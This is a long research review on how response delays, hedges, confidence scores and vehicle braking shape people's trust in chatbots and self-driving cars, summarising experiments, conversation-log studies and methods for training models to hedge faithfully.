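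In *A system's response time and its psychological consequences*, Efendić gives a different reason to adjust response times. Algorithms tend to predict more accurately than people, so managers could set the timing to make their staff trust the predictions more. Given his findings, this would often mean making an algorithm seem faster, though a longer wait might help with tasks that people consider difficult.

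Critics object that users cannot check how long a machine needed to answer, and Tan and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They cite Shi's work on deceptive design, where "performative deliberation" means pauses and slow pacing that imitate mental effort and lead users to credit a system with reasoning it hasn't done. They add that people who know little about a subject may be the most easily impressed, and that even a short artificial wait could be risky in medicine or finance. Tan also told WSN that a designer who wanted a model to seem more powerful than it is "could just make it slow".

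Defenders can reply that some deception is benevolent, because a false cue may help users make better decisions. Tan and colleagues think this depends on context, including whether a truthful alternative exists. They recommend explaining deliberate delays to users or giving them control over the timing. Gnewuch and colleagues warn that artificial delays can backfire with experienced users. They propose studying what happens when people can switch the delays off.

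A pause meant to give people time to think should still work if they know it is deliberate, but one meant to make an answer look thoughtful probably would not. A designer who needs to keep a delay secret is therefore likely to be relying on people mistaking it for a sign of careful thought.

There is little evidence so far that waiting for an answer to begin makes people think harder. Only five of the 140 people who noticed a delay in Tan and colleagues' study described using the time productively, for example to reread the instructions. In Lavnikevich's text experiment, people took 0.15 to 0.25 seconds longer to decide after the long wait, but their accuracy hardly changed. A pause between reading the answer and acting on it would give users more opportunity to find a mistake, because during the initial wait they have no answer to examine.

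The commercial case is uncertain too. In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), when users watched answers being written, longer waits did not detectably improve their opinion of the answers, and long waits made them less likely to keep asking. Even when the algorithm is better than the staff on average, adjusting the speed of every prediction under Efendić's proposal would also raise trust in wrong predictions as well as right ones, and would remove any information in the original timing.

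## Records of chatbots and vehicles in use

In most of the experiments so far, people judged hedges, delays and braking because researchers had asked them to. Logs of real conversations and footage of real streets record what people do when they have a question of their own or need to cross a road, but researchers usually can't tell from these records why the machine hesitated or whether its answer was right.

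### A lottery between fresh and stored answers

The French Ministry of Culture's website compar:IA has come close to running a large experiment on response speed. Visitors put a question to two anonymous language models, see the answers side by side, and can vote for one or declare a tie. In March 2026 the site began reusing answers to save money. If a model had recently answered the same opening question, the site chose at random between replaying a stored answer and having the model write a new one. In *Worth the Wait?*, Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng used this randomization to study how the delivery of an answer affects people's votes.

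Fresh answers streamed onto the screen as the model wrote them. To make replays look similar, the developers split each stored text into about fifteen pieces with short pauses between them. A software bug shortened the pauses whenever the other model produced text, so the median replay took 0.3 seconds to appear in full, compared with 4.3 seconds for fresh answers to the same questions.

The draw covered 11,699 answers between 16 March and 18 May, and 65% of them were replays. Chen and colleagues compared replayed and fresh answers from the same model to the same question. Within these groups, replays were no more common at particular times of day, among experienced visitors or on one side of the screen, as one would expect from a fair lottery. The core of their statistical model is

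change in the left answer's chance of winning = β × (left replayed − right replayed)

where "replayed" is 1 for a replay and 0 for a fresh answer. After adjustments for the question, the pair of models and the week, β was −25.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −34 to −17. This estimate comes from 1,005 decisive votes, meaning votes that were not ties. In the 474 that set a replay against a fresh answer, the replay won 22%.

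To test whether stored answers did worse because they were worse texts, the researchers found 265 texts that had received decisive votes both when streamed and when replayed to different visitors. With each text weighted equally, the same words won 57% of their votes when streamed and 29% when replayed. The lottery did not decide all of these appearances, so the comparison is not fully random, but the wording can't explain the difference. Stale information can't explain much of it either. Without questions that depended on the date or current events, the penalty in the lottery was still 24.7 points.

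Visitors could also attach descriptions to their votes. The table shows, in percentage points, how replaying an answer changed the use of three of these descriptions relative to the answer beside it.

| Description | Same model and question | Identical text |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −21.0 | −23.2 |
| Superficial | +12.7 | +12.2 |
| Incorrect | +8.0 | +7.0 |

Some voters therefore mistook a feature of the delivery for a fault in the answer, but they may not have believed that the facts were wrong. People chose the optional descriptions along with the vote, so a voter who simply disliked the replay could have looked for a reason afterwards. Many of the repeated questions were also short and easy, such as the capital of France, so someone could vote against an instant "Paris" and still believe it was correct.

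### Visible work and the labor illusion

Chen and colleagues relate the penalty to the "labor illusion", people's tendency to value a service more when they can see it working. *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) reports five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. People sometimes preferred a site that showed its work while they waited over one that returned identical results instantly. Showing the search raised the service's perceived value, but changing the number of sites searched did not. With the search displayed, perceived value tended to fall as the wait increased from 10 to 60 seconds.

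In a chatbot, the text being written takes the place of the travel site's progress display. Readers may take its gradual appearance as evidence of effort and give less credit to an answer that arrives complete. Or they may find text easier to follow when it appears at a comfortable pace, and skim a block that appears all at once. The penalty for arriving complete was 19 points when the two answers averaged under 300 characters and 48 points when they averaged over 1,500. A larger penalty for longer answers would fit the skimming explanation, but a separate test found no clear trend with length.

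Telling some readers that software sets the pace of the text, regardless of how much work the model did, could help decide between these explanations. The penalty should shrink if it comes from beliefs about effort, and persist if it comes from ease of reading. Chen and colleagues propose such an experiment but have not run it.

A replay may also look odd next to an answer that is still being written. Visitors' thumbs-up ratings of individual answers offer a way to check this. When both answers were fresh, visitors gave a thumbs-up to 5.6% of answers. The rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for a replay beside a fresh answer and 1.4 points lower for a replay beside another replay. By this measure, the contrast with a fresh answer seems to account for about half of the penalty.

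None of these explanations requires voters to think about the model's uncertainty, which the speed of a stored answer can't reveal anyway.

### Slow answers on busy days

The lottery compared answers that appeared at once with answers that unfolded. To study longer and shorter waits, Chen and colleagues used 324,029 conversations on the same site in which both answers were fresh. Raw response times would have been misleading, because a hard question can produce an answer that is both slow and good. The researchers therefore calculated

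slowness = log(actual time) − log(typical time for that model and amount of text)

so a slowness of 0.7 means that an answer took about twice as long as usual. Some kinds of text might still be slower to produce than others. For a stricter test, the researchers used only the slowness they could predict from how slowly the same model had answered other visitors that day. A busy provider delays everyone's answers, whatever they ask.

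In the stricter test, doubling the time changed an answer's chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval). This rules out a large benefit from waiting but not a modest loss. Another analysis that ignored which model was on the left did find a loss.

Slow answers also discouraged people from continuing. Doubling the wait lowered the share of visitors who asked a second question, which averaged 23%, by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from very long waits. The share was 3.6 points lower in the slowest tenth of conversations, where the median wait was 111 seconds, than in the fastest tenth. It hardly varied among the fastest 80%.

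A similar pattern appeared in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who received free access in return for sharing their chats with researchers. The analysis covered 4,378,514 replies from April 2023 to July 2025, with a median response time of six seconds. In a comparison of models used during the same hour, a wait about twice as long lowered the chance of another message by an estimated 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 39%. The effect was clear for the older GPT-3.5 models and for replies later in a conversation. It was not detectable for GPT-4-class models or first replies, so it may be weaker in newer products.

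People may stop asking a chatbot questions because they have lost confidence in it, or because they are bored, short of time or satisfied with the answer. Follow-up questions are a better measure of how much waiting deters people than of how they interpret the delay.

Tan and colleagues found that answers seem more thoughtful when the first word comes later, but the busy-day results show that designers can't assume the same of answers that are written slowly. The results can't show whether the effect occurs outside the laboratory. On compar:IA, the two answers appear together once both models have begun, so visitors wait equally long for the first word of each and can't prefer one model because of that wait. A designer who adds a delay to make answers seem thoughtful also risks losing follow-up questions, and ratings collected after set tasks would not reveal that loss.

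### Replies to hedged answers

Conversation logs also contain users' replies to hedged answers. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 pairs, each a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from WildChat and from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users of several chatbots had shared publicly.

In 368,644 pairs, the chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user responded. A language model sorted these responses into *checking* (asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?"), *challenging* (disputing the answer or offering a correction) and *accepting* (carrying on without doing either). Users checked or challenged in 28.7% of these pairs.

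The researchers searched the answers for expressions of uncertainty and compared the responses that followed. For checking, the comparison is

ratio = (checks ÷ acceptances after hedged answers) ÷ (checks ÷ acceptances after other answers)

with adjustments for the topic, the chatbot, the length of the answer and its place in the conversation. The last column of the table divides the ratio for checking by the ratio for challenging.

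| Opening topic | Checking | Challenging | Checking relative to challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Technical help | 1.08 | 0.86 | 1.26 |
| Seeking information | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Writing | 1.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| Practical guidance | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.96 |

A ratio of 1.10 is small. If 100 users checked a plain answer for every 700 who accepted one, about 110 would check a hedged answer for every 700 who accepted one. By comparison, when a chatbot declined part or all of a request, the ratios were 1.83 for checking and 2.09 for challenging.

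In technical help, users challenged hedged answers less often than unhedged ones and checked them slightly more often. The drop in challenges accounts for most of the gap between checking and challenging. Perhaps users have less to object to when a fix that "might" work fails than when a promised one does, but the logs can't confirm this. Across all topics, the gap was only 6%, and in ShareChat alone there was none.

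The true link between hedges and checking may be somewhat stronger than measured. A reviewer read about 20 answers that the search had flagged as uncertain and found that only 72% were. If users checked the other 28% as often as plain answers, and the search missed no hedges, the ratio for checking would rise from 1.10 to about 1.14. This correction is rough because the review was so small. The search also flagged an answer for a single hedge anywhere in the text, and it flagged 62% of the answers from the chatbot Grok. Users have little reason to react to a qualification they see in most answers.

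Users' responses to a chatbot's answer seem to depend more on the subject and the person asking than on the answer's wording. The opening topic, the type of request and the stage of the conversation predicted users' responses with a score of 0.592, where 0.5 is chance. Features of the answer, including hedges, links and refusals, scored 0.551. In conversations with at least five usable exchanges, the most sceptical tenth of users checked or challenged at least about 70% of the answers.

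### What a transcript leaves out

In a chat log, someone who reads a hedged answer, confirms it on another website and carries on counts as accepting it, which could hide much of the effect of hedges. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, comparing the internet searches people reported after first-person hedges with those reported after plain answers gives a ratio of about 1.7, by the same kind of calculation. Nearly all of that checking would be missing from a chat log.

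Biswas and Lin also did not assess whether the answers were correct, so their results don't show whether users checked the answers that were wrong. The value of the extra checking depends on how reliably the hedges mark wrong answers, as with Chatbots A and B in the worked example.

The logs also don't record why the model hedged. A difficult question can lead the model to write "perhaps" and the user to ask for a source, even if the user never noticed the "perhaps". Adjusting for the opening topic removes only part of this problem, because questions within a topic vary in difficulty and conversations drift to other subjects. The ratios therefore describe what tends to follow a hedge, which the hedge may not have caused.

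The analysis leaves out every answer that received no reply. It therefore misses users who left because a hedge put them off, as well as users who left satisfied. Slow answers are probably underrepresented too, because long waits make people less likely to continue.

### Cars that stop without explanation

Footage of self-driving cars also can't show how confident the car was, because the camera has no access to the software. It does show how people react when a car stops or creeps for no obvious reason.

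In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, filmed by enthusiasts testing self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one of their examples. A family of four was waiting to cross a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car slowed as it approached, and the parents waved it on. It stopped beside them instead and stayed for 11 seconds. When the family began to cross, the car moved off and they jumped back onto the pavement. A passenger rolled down the window and shouted, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

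The family had good reason to think the car was giving way, because it had slowed down, did not go when they offered to let it pass, and stood still for longer than most drivers would. Luo and colleagues' hesitant car also slowed and then sped up, but it always stopped in the end, so nobody in the virtual street could be misled in this way.

Drivers face a similar problem with self-driving cars, which often stop without making it clear whether they are yielding, as Brown, Pelikan and Broth explain in *Walking with Robots* (2026). A car may appear to wait for another driver and then set off just as that driver does, leaving both stuck. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes this at American four-way junctions, where the first car to arrive normally goes first. The self-driving car stops, takes a long time to decide, then starts at the same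 moment as someone else and stops again.

Brown (2024) points out in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* that drivers can combine small movements to make and accept offers, show urgency or ask others to let them through. Other road users read a stationary car as part of this exchange, whether or not the stop was meant as a signal. Hannah Pelikan, who has filmed self-driving shuttle buses, told Stockholm University that "simply showing uncertainty by stopping can in itself create new problems". She thinks a vehicle should sometimes accelerate promptly when people make room for it.

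Slower machines cause the same trouble indoors. Brown and colleagues recorded six hours of video of two robotic cleaning systems at a large European airport. When a robot halts suddenly, people nearby may also halt, unsure whether to walk on or let it pass. The researchers also cite work on robots that freeze in crowds because they can't predict a path that keeps a safe distance from everyone. Those stops come from something like uncertainty. According to Brown, self-driving cars in San Francisco also stopped and blocked traffic, possibly because of fog. People behind such a car can't easily tell whether it has stopped because of poor visibility or broken down.

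### Going around, cutting in and losing patience

In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), people who had used driverless taxis said that other drivers cut in front of the cautious cars, which then braked hard. One remembered seeing a taxi stopped for more than 30 minutes. Earlier observations of Norwegian shuttle buses by the research institute TØI suggest that driving cautiously can lead a vehicle to stop more often. Many cyclists overtook the slow shuttles, which made the shuttles stop frequently. However, aggressive behaviour towards the shuttles was uncommon, and its frequency did not change over the months of observation.

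In *It's just another car driving*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed Americans who had encountered driverless cars on public roads. They found links between what the cars did, such as getting stuck, and people's trust, frustration and anger. A driver may be frustrated because they have correctly concluded that the car is uncertain what to do.

A car that creeps forward can be as hard to interpret as one that stops. A video described in CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* appears to show a Waymo taxi in the path of an ambulance after a shooting. The car inches forward without clearing the way until a police officer gets in and drives it off. Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to make room. If so, onlookers could easily have mistaken the start of a slow turn for indecision.

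A stop can be dangerous even when nobody has time to interpret it. On 25 May 2026, its first day with passengers, a self-driving bus in Gothenburg braked and a tram hit it from behind. Nobody was hurt, according to Gulf Today's *Self-driving bus in Sweden crashes with tram on first day* (2026). The transport company's statement did not say why the bus had braked, so the crash is not evidence of hesitation, but it does show why stopping is not automatically the safe response to doubt. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) makes the same point about cities in general and argues that automated vehicles need ways to interact with people instead of relying on a passive stop.

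Smooth driving does not always reassure people either. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) examines 23 recorded cases in which pedestrians hesitated as a vehicle turned left, nine of them involving automated vehicles. Some pedestrians slowed down even though the automated vehicle had made no sudden movement, possibly because it had not visibly slowed for them. This is plausible, but the recordings contain no interviews with the pedestrians that could confirm it.

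None of this footage shows how often self-driving cars confuse people, because enthusiasts choose what to film and upload, and researchers choose the moments that go wrong. The cars have also changed since 2023. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars have begun to drive more like humans. Police pulled one over after an illegal U-turn, and people have reported others rolling through stops. Long, unexplained halts may therefore be rarer than the early videos suggest, although Brown and Pelikan were still describing the problem in February 2026.

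### Agreement and conflict with the experiments

The lottery results conflict with Efendić and colleagues' finding that people trust an algorithm's predictions more when they come quickly. On compar:IA, people were more likely to call an answer incorrect when it appeared all at once. The tasks may explain the difference, since a sales forecast is a single number that people expect a computer to produce easily, while a written answer normally appears gradually. The compar:IA result looks closer to Tan and colleagues' finding that answers seemed least thoughtful after the shortest wait. But visitors to compar:IA waited equally long for both answers to begin, so the two results probably have different causes.

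Both the experiments and the logs link hedges to more doubt from users, but the link is much stronger in the experiments. People in experiments often rejected an answer because it opened with "I'm not sure", whereas users in everyday conversations checked and challenged hedged answers only slightly more often than others. Part of the gap could be due to private searches, which the logs would miss. The position of the hedges could also contribute, since most of the experiments put them at the start of the answer. The large effects in the experiments are therefore a poor guide to how users react to the hedges that chatbots usually write.

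The road footage supports Tian and colleagues' finding that people tend to take slow driving as a sign of giving way. It also shows why that mistake could be more dangerous on a real street than in their simulator, where a small gap usually kept people from stepping out. The family in the video had no such warning, because the car had already stopped beside the kerb and they could judge only from the fact that it wasn't moving.

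## Trials of clearer signals

In everyday conversations, users react only slightly to a chatbot's hedges, which are often a poor guide to its errors. Researchers have tried adding a signal to the screen, such as a percentage or a coloured word, without changing the answer. They have also tried changing the wording so that the model hedges when its internal confidence is low. The added signal should help most if users overlook doubt, and the new wording should help most if the hedges are in the wrong places.

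### Marking words, relations or whole answers

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three displays with 192 people in the United States, 48 to a group. Participants answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on four of them. They all read the same AI answers and could follow the links in them or search the web. One group saw no marks, and each of the others saw one display:

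- For whole answers, a red bar showed a single uncertainty score, which the model had supplied when asked.
- For relations, a diagram showed the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- For words, the background was a darker red the lower the probability the model had assigned to the word.

| | No marks | Whole answer | Relations | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
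| Said they relied on the AI | 67.5% | 64.7% | 74.3% | 63.5% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Participants' accuracy | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Marking words significantly raised agreement with the AI, with an odds ratio of 1.62 after allowing for differences between people and questions. Agreement rose by about six percentage points for right and wrong answers alike, so the marks did not help people tell them apart. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the marks reassured people. If most words have little shading, a reader may assume that those parts of the answer are correct. But the probability of a word is different from the probability that a claim is true. A model may split its probability between two synonyms in a true sentence and give nearly all of it to a wrong date.

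The relation diagram reduced outside checking. People clicked links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without marks (odds ratio 0.42), and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2% (odds ratio 0.81). One of the paper's confidence intervals for link clicks extends to 103%, so these figures may be clicks per question instead of shares of questions. The researchers think people used the diagram in place of outside evidence, although people who saw it didn't agree with the AI any more often.

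The whole-answer score lowered people's confidence in their own answers by 0.23 standard deviations, and the diagram lowered it by 0.40. This may be an improvement, since people who saw no marks rated their confidence above 4 out of 5 while getting about a third of the questions wrong.

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. But in Kim and colleagues' experiment with similar questions, even first-person hedges placed at random made people more accurate. Saying "I'm not sure" may prompt more useful checking than a score does, but the two experiments used different people and interfaces.

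Villavicencio and colleagues used a different measure of uncertainty and a different visual design for each level of detail, because such systems work that way in practice. They therefore compared three complete displays and couldn't isolate the effect of finer detail. They also left the model's scores uncorrected, and better scores might have helped people more.

### Helping people choose what to check

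*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system meant to help people check long answers in limited time. It picks out doubtful words, sentences and passages, as well as statements that seem to conflict, and ranks them by how much they need checking. Each one has a card with an explanation of what might be wrong and a suggested next step, such as searching the web or asking another model.

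Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 each reviewed one long answer with U-Lens and another with a simpler display, which labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Each person could make up to five checks before passing the text to an imaginary teammate.

| | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on statements without errors (of 5) | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Time taken | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
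| Accuracy of judgements on checked items | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 3.59 | 2.75 |

Every difference except the one in accuracy was statistically significant. The figures for checks and accuracy seem to leave out two of the 18 people, since 18 whole numbers can't average 0.13. With 16 people, the totals would be two wasted checks with U-Lens and 28 with the labels.

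Both displays used the same formula to score sentences, so the improvement probably came from the finer targets, the ranking and the explanations. People still decided for themselves, following the system's main suggestion in only 43 of 90 checks.

A count of wasted checks does not include errors in text that nobody checked. Six participants worried that following the marks would break up their reading or make them miss other problems, and one said, "I did not read the unmarked content very carefully". U-Lens could therefore make checking more efficient while encouraging people to trust the text it leaves unmarked.

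### Removing or blurring doubtful content

Software that can identify doubtful statements could remove them instead of marking them. Do and Geyer (2025) tested this in *Hide or Highlight* with 148 IBM employees, who played the role of journalists and read ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people. On average, 43% of the facts in the original biographies were wrong. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could follow a link to Wikipedia to check.

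| Version of the biography | Correct judgements | Belief that the system is trustworthy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 3.22 |
| Wrong parts highlighted | 66% | 3.23 |
| Right parts highlighted | 78% | 3.31 |
| Wrong parts removed | 86% | 3.87 |
| Wrong parts made vague | 90% | 3.87 |

The vague version might say that someone moved to "another country in the 1950s" instead of to Paris in 1950. Removing the incorrect parts or making them vague led to significantly better judgements than highlighting them, but the improvement over the original text was not significant. Both versions significantly increased trust compared with the original.

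The poor result for highlighting is surprising because the highlights were accurate. Human fact-checkers had labelled every fact, so anyone who rejected the highlighted statements and accepted the rest would have made almost no mistakes. Even accurate marks may not help if people don't use them.

Removal also relied on perfect labels of which statements were wrong. In practice, software has to estimate this and will delete some true statements, much as Yona and colleagues' simulated model had to withhold right answers to avoid wrong ones. Making a statement vague preserves more information than removing it, but doesn't show the reader that the original detail was in doubt. Do and Geyer suggest letting people reveal hidden text by moving the mouse over it, and don't recommend hiding content in high-stakes decisions that need human oversight.

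### Training models to hedge faithfully

Changing the wording requires a way to connect hedges with the model's internal confidence. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, do this with a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning:

1. The model answers a question ten times.
2. For each answer, the researchers estimate confidence as the share of the other nine answers that don't contradict it.
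3. They look up a matching phrase in a table based on how people interpret such phrases. "Possible" covers confidence from 0.40 to 0.55, "likely" from 0.55 to 0.70, and "certain" anything above 0.90.
4. A second model works the phrase into the answer, or a template adds it at the end.
5. The researchers train the original model on the questions and hedged answers.

Suppose the model answers a question ten times. One answer is that Woody Allen directed a film, and four of the other nine agree. The model's confidence in that answer is 4/9, or 0.44, so the training example becomes "It is possible that Woody Allen directed the film". After training, the model can produce a suitable hedge in a single reply, without answering ten times. The method needs no answer key because it aims only to match the hedge to the model's confidence.

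The training set used 5,654 questions about obscure facts. The table shows faithfulness scores for the model OLMo2 13B. A score of 1 means the wording matches the model's internal confidence perfectly, and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. For the last row, the researchers instead trained the model to predict its confidence as a number.

| | Obscure facts (PopQA) | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
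| Original model | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Original model, asked to express uncertainty | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Trained, hedge added at the end | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Trained, hedge worked into the answer | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Trained to predict a number | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The improvement carried over to two sets of questions that the model had not trained on. Training the model to work hedges into its answers slightly lowered its accuracy, from 23.6% to 21.9% on obscure facts, from 44.7% to 41.4% on Natural Questions and from 66.1% to 65.7% on TriviaQA.

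To produce these scores, GPT-5 judged how decisive each answer sounded using the same table of phrases that the researchers had used for training. A high score therefore shows that the model learned the table, but readers may interpret the phrases differently. Terranova and colleagues collected better data for choosing phrases. They asked people to give a range of confidence for hedges that models had written in seven languages, then fitted a distribution to each hedge, which preserves the disagreement between readers.

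Some of the trained model's answers would probably confuse people. On obscure facts, 54% of its answers used one of the two lowest categories of hedge, "impossible" and "almost impossible". When asked who directed a film, the model might name someone and then say it was impossible that this person directed it. Most readers would think the model knew the name was wrong, when it was guessing among many names. "I don't know, but my best guess is" would describe its state better.

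Eikema and colleagues also found that 94 of the 932 test answers became less faithful after training, often because the model hedged answers that it gave consistently. All the tests used short factual questions. Faithful hedging doesn't flag wrong answers that the model gives consistently, because the model will learn to state them as certain.

### Prompting models to hedge faithfully

Prompting is cheaper than training and works with models whose internal workings are private. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write instructions for other models. The most effective instructions described the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gave examples of suitable hedges. Such instructions are called metacognitive prompts, after metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The model has to judge its own confidence because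 nobody calculates it beforehand.

These prompts raised average faithfulness by up to 0.30 compared with ordinary prompts, and by up to 0.24 compared with a simple request to express uncertainty. On obscure facts, GPT-4o mini's score was 0.75 with these prompts, up from 0.57 with the simple request. Human raters preferred the answers from these prompts to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons, though this doesn't show that the hedges would help them make better decisions.

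The examples of hedges probably accounted for much of the improvement. When Liu and colleagues removed the metacognitive language and kept the hedging advice, the four models they tested retained about half to three-quarters of the improvement. The metacognitive language still helped, but the results don't establish that it made the models examine their own uncertainty.

Liu and Cohan later tested whether a metacognitive prompt gives hedges more distinct and stable meanings. The first pair of columns shows how much internal confidence varied between hedges, as a percentage of the mean. The second pair shows the typical error when someone applies a hedge's meaning on one task to another.

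| Model | Variation between hedges, ordinary prompt | Variation, metacognitive prompt | Error across tasks, ordinary prompt | Error, metacognitive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 22% | 15% | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29% | 13% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 11% | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17% | 12% | 0.13 | 0.16 |

With the metacognitive prompt, the hedges became less distinct and no more stable across tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the higher faithfulness scores. The two measures may disagree because faithfulness gives equal weight to each level of confidence, while the variation measure gives equal weight to each hedge.

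Improving the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy can also worsen the match between its words and its confidence, so developers have to measure both. When Liu and colleagues tried two methods designed to make confidence a better guide to accuracy, GPT-4o mini's faithfulness on obscure facts fell from 0.57 to 0.21 with one and to 0.13 with the other. A simpler statistical adjustment had mixed effects.

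Another approach trains a model to hedge in ways that help a listener decide whether to accept its answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes training in which a simulated listener accepts or rejects the model's answers. The model is rewarded when the listener accepts a right answer, and penalized when the listener accepts a wrong one or rejects a right one. This training requires questions with known answers and a simulated listener that reacts as people do.

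### The case for and against numbers

A percentage is less vague than "probably", but it may be wrong. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the main models answered 16% to 29% of a set of hard ten-option questions correctly, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points above the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, so they had better information than they reported. The survey mentions evidence that models produce these percentages partly by imitating their training text.

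People may also misunderstand what a number refers to. Some pedestrians thought the car's percentage was its battery level. On the car, 20% meant low confidence, but in Villavicencio and colleagues' display, a bar filled to 20% meant low uncertainty. Some participants in that study complained that they didn't know how the system had calculated its scores.

Even researchers differ in how they ask models for confidence scores. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a prompt that defines the score as how likely the answer is to be correct, with 70 meaning "moderately confident". *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes a prompt for a "confidence score between 0 and 100" that doesn't define the score. A user who sees "70" can't tell whether it is meant as a probability.

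A more serious objection is that people may treat a number as a substitute for checking. The relation diagram gives this some support, but the diagram also summarised the arguments, and people may have relied on that summary more than on the scores. The whole-answer score is a better test of a number alone, and it did not significantly reduce link clicks or searches. The evidence is therefore stronger against detailed displays that look like a completed analysis than against percentages in general.

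The best reply to these objections is that people can test a stated probability against outcomes. If a chatbot gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence and 600 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* could easily measure models' exaggerated confidence because the models had given it as numbers. Researchers can also test whether hedges are more common on wrong answers, as Sadi and colleagues did. But to show that "likely" was overconfident, they first have to agree on what probability it means, and tone is even harder to convert into a probability.

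Testing whether stated confidence matches accuracy requires many answers. Even if a system's 80% confidence is accurate, it would normally get between 72 and 88 of 100 such answers right, and a single error at 90% confidence proves very little. Most users never collect enough results, so the test is more useful to developers, auditors and large organisations.

Developers can use the results to correct the numbers before users see them. Mei and colleagues did something similar for U-Lens. Another model searched the web and labelled passages from earlier answers as supported or unsupported, and the team fitted U-Lens's scoring formula to these passages. But even well-calibrated numbers may not show which answers to check.

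### Combining numbers with tone

Few experiments show how people respond to a number and a tone together. Adding numbers to the climate panel's phrases improved people's interpretations, but those phrases were already fairly explicit. In Luo and colleagues' virtual street, the vehicle displaying 20% braked smoothly, and participants seemed to give more weight to the braking than to the display. The researchers did not test a low percentage with hesitant braking.

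Something similar may have happened in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment. They added the scores without changing the text, so a sentence could sound certain while its score showed considerable doubt. People's confidence in the AI's answers did not differ significantly between the groups, possibly because the fluent text mattered more to them than the scores. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't test wording that became less certain along with the score.

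*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares hedges, numerical scores and refusals to answer, using short stories in which the researchers control the evidence. It examines how models express doubt and leaves open how people would interpret a mixture of these signals.

Eikema and colleagues propose personalising hedges in future work. Software would calculate a model's confidence as a number and then choose the word that a particular user understands to mean that probability. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60% and someone who takes it to mean 80% would see different words for the same answer.
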